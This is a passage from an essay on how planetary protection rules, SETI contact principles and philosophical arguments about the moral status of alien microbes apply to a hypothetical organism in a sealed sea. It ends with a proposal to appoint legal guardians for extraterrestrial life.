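If the sealed sea were on a moon such as Europa, international guidelines would already apply. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific body, maintains a voluntary planetary protection policy to help countries comply with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The policy has two objectives, which are to keep missions from compromising the scientific study of how life began and evolved, and to protect the Earth from anything that spacecraft bring back (COSPAR, 2026). It does not list protecting the interests of whatever lives there as an objective.

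The newest rules cover icy worlds. Unless a mission team can justify a lower category, it must show that the chance of introducing a living Earth organism into any environment warmer than −28 °C is below 1 in 10,000 over a thousand years. COSPAR chose that temperature because no known Earth organism can replicate below it. The rule would greatly benefit the ice-sea organism, since an invading microbe might infect it or eat its food, but it would benefit only because scientists want to find its sea uncontaminated.

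The difference shows wherever the entity's interests and those of science diverge. A sterile warm probe would raise no concern about contamination, even if its heat could harm the entity. The policy considers the heat of a landing only because it might open a path to warmer places below. If scientists found something alive and replicating in a sample brought to Earth, they should keep it contained unless they had sterilised the sample, which would kill it. This rule is a sensible way to protect the Earth, but nobody would write it in quite those terms for a being whose welfare was at stake.

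The policy is a better guide to the order in which to investigate. Robots should evaluate any uncharacterised site on Mars before a crew enters it, and nobody should relax the guidelines for later missions without scientific review. COSPAR also limits the period of special caution to 50 years from launch for Mars and a thousand years from the start of this century for icy worlds. Missions can go ahead during that time if they meet the conditions. A thousand years would be far too long to wait before playing a pulse, but the general approach of restricting how people explore, and eventually deciding whether to renew the restrictions, suits the organism well.

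The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (June 2026), which replaced a 2010 version, sets out principles for contact with intelligent aliens. Under these principles, researchers who think they have detected alien technology should have independent observers check the evidence. Once they have confirmed the detection, they should report it to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until international consultations have considered whether to do so.

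The declaration covers only evidence of intelligent life and its technology, so it wouldn't apply to the organism unless its pulses turned out to be such evidence. Even for the beings it does cover, it offers no guidance on how to treat them. Its ethics section covers how researchers should handle the evidence, working with ethicists and with responsibility towards the global human community. The omission is understandable, because the most likely discovery is a signal from so far away that nobody could harm the sender. The rule against replying is still worth adopting. No researcher should decide alone to answer the pulses, since whatever the organisms learn from the first answer may affect every later attempt to communicate.

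### Do alien microbes matter for their own sake?

Philosophers have thought more about what we would owe to simple life beyond Earth. In *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms* (2005), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that any organism with interests, even rudimentary ones, deserves moral consideration whether or not it is related to life on Earth. In a later article, *Originism*, he argues that a different biochemistry is not in itself a reason to treat an organism differently, though he allows that a separate origin might matter in other ways.

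Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life*, doubts that microbes have experiences but thinks they may still matter for their own sake. He asks the reader to compare a universe that contains only a sterile planet with one that contains only a planet with simple life. If the second is better, even though nobody will ever visit it, then life has value apart from its use to us. He concludes that we shouldn't endanger any ecosystem on Europa without compelling need.

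One reader, Garret Merriam, replied that he didn't share the intuition once he assumed that no conscious being would ever evolve on the planet or come across it. He thinks things are valuable only to or for someone. Schwitzgebel answers that well-informed, social beings who reflected for long enough would probably come to value complex systems for their own sake. That is a guess about what such beings would think, and Merriam could reasonably make a different one. The example may also prompt us to imagine ourselves admiring the planet, which it is supposed to exclude.

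Persson offers a way around the disagreement by arguing that extraterrestrial life without moral status could still have value to beings that do have it, and that they could value it as an end as well as a means. If enough people care about life on Europa in this way, they have a reason to protect it that doesn't depend on its having interests. But that reason would weaken if people cared less, so it is the wrong kind of reason for protecting the ice-sea organism.

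Another of Schwitzgebel's readers noticed that we would happily kill a few alien microbes as samples but would refuse to kill them all. This would be hard to explain if each microbe had rights, so the reader suggested that we value the microbes for their rarity. Cockell's position is similar in practice. In *Planetary protection*, he says that microorganisms have intrinsic value at every level, from the individual to the community, but accepts that for individuals this value can only be theoretical.

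Protecting the population rather than each individual seems right for microbes, but it would be dangerous to apply that rule to the organism. Taking one of several thousand would do the population almost no harm, yet it could still hurt the one taken if each can suffer. The explorers don't know whether individuals can suffer, so before taking a sample they should have to show that the population can spare it and that they have done what they can to avoid hurting the individual.

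Someone has to hold the explorers to these conditions. Nautilus' *Extraterrestrials are People, Too* reports a proposal by three British researchers to give alien life and its ecosystems legal standing, with guardians to represent them when people plan missions. The idea comes from the rights of nature movement, which has won legal protection for rivers and forests. A guardian would know no more about the organism's needs than anyone else, and might mistake a guess for its wishes. But the guardian could still check whether the explorers had met the condition for their next step, and refuse if they hadn't.
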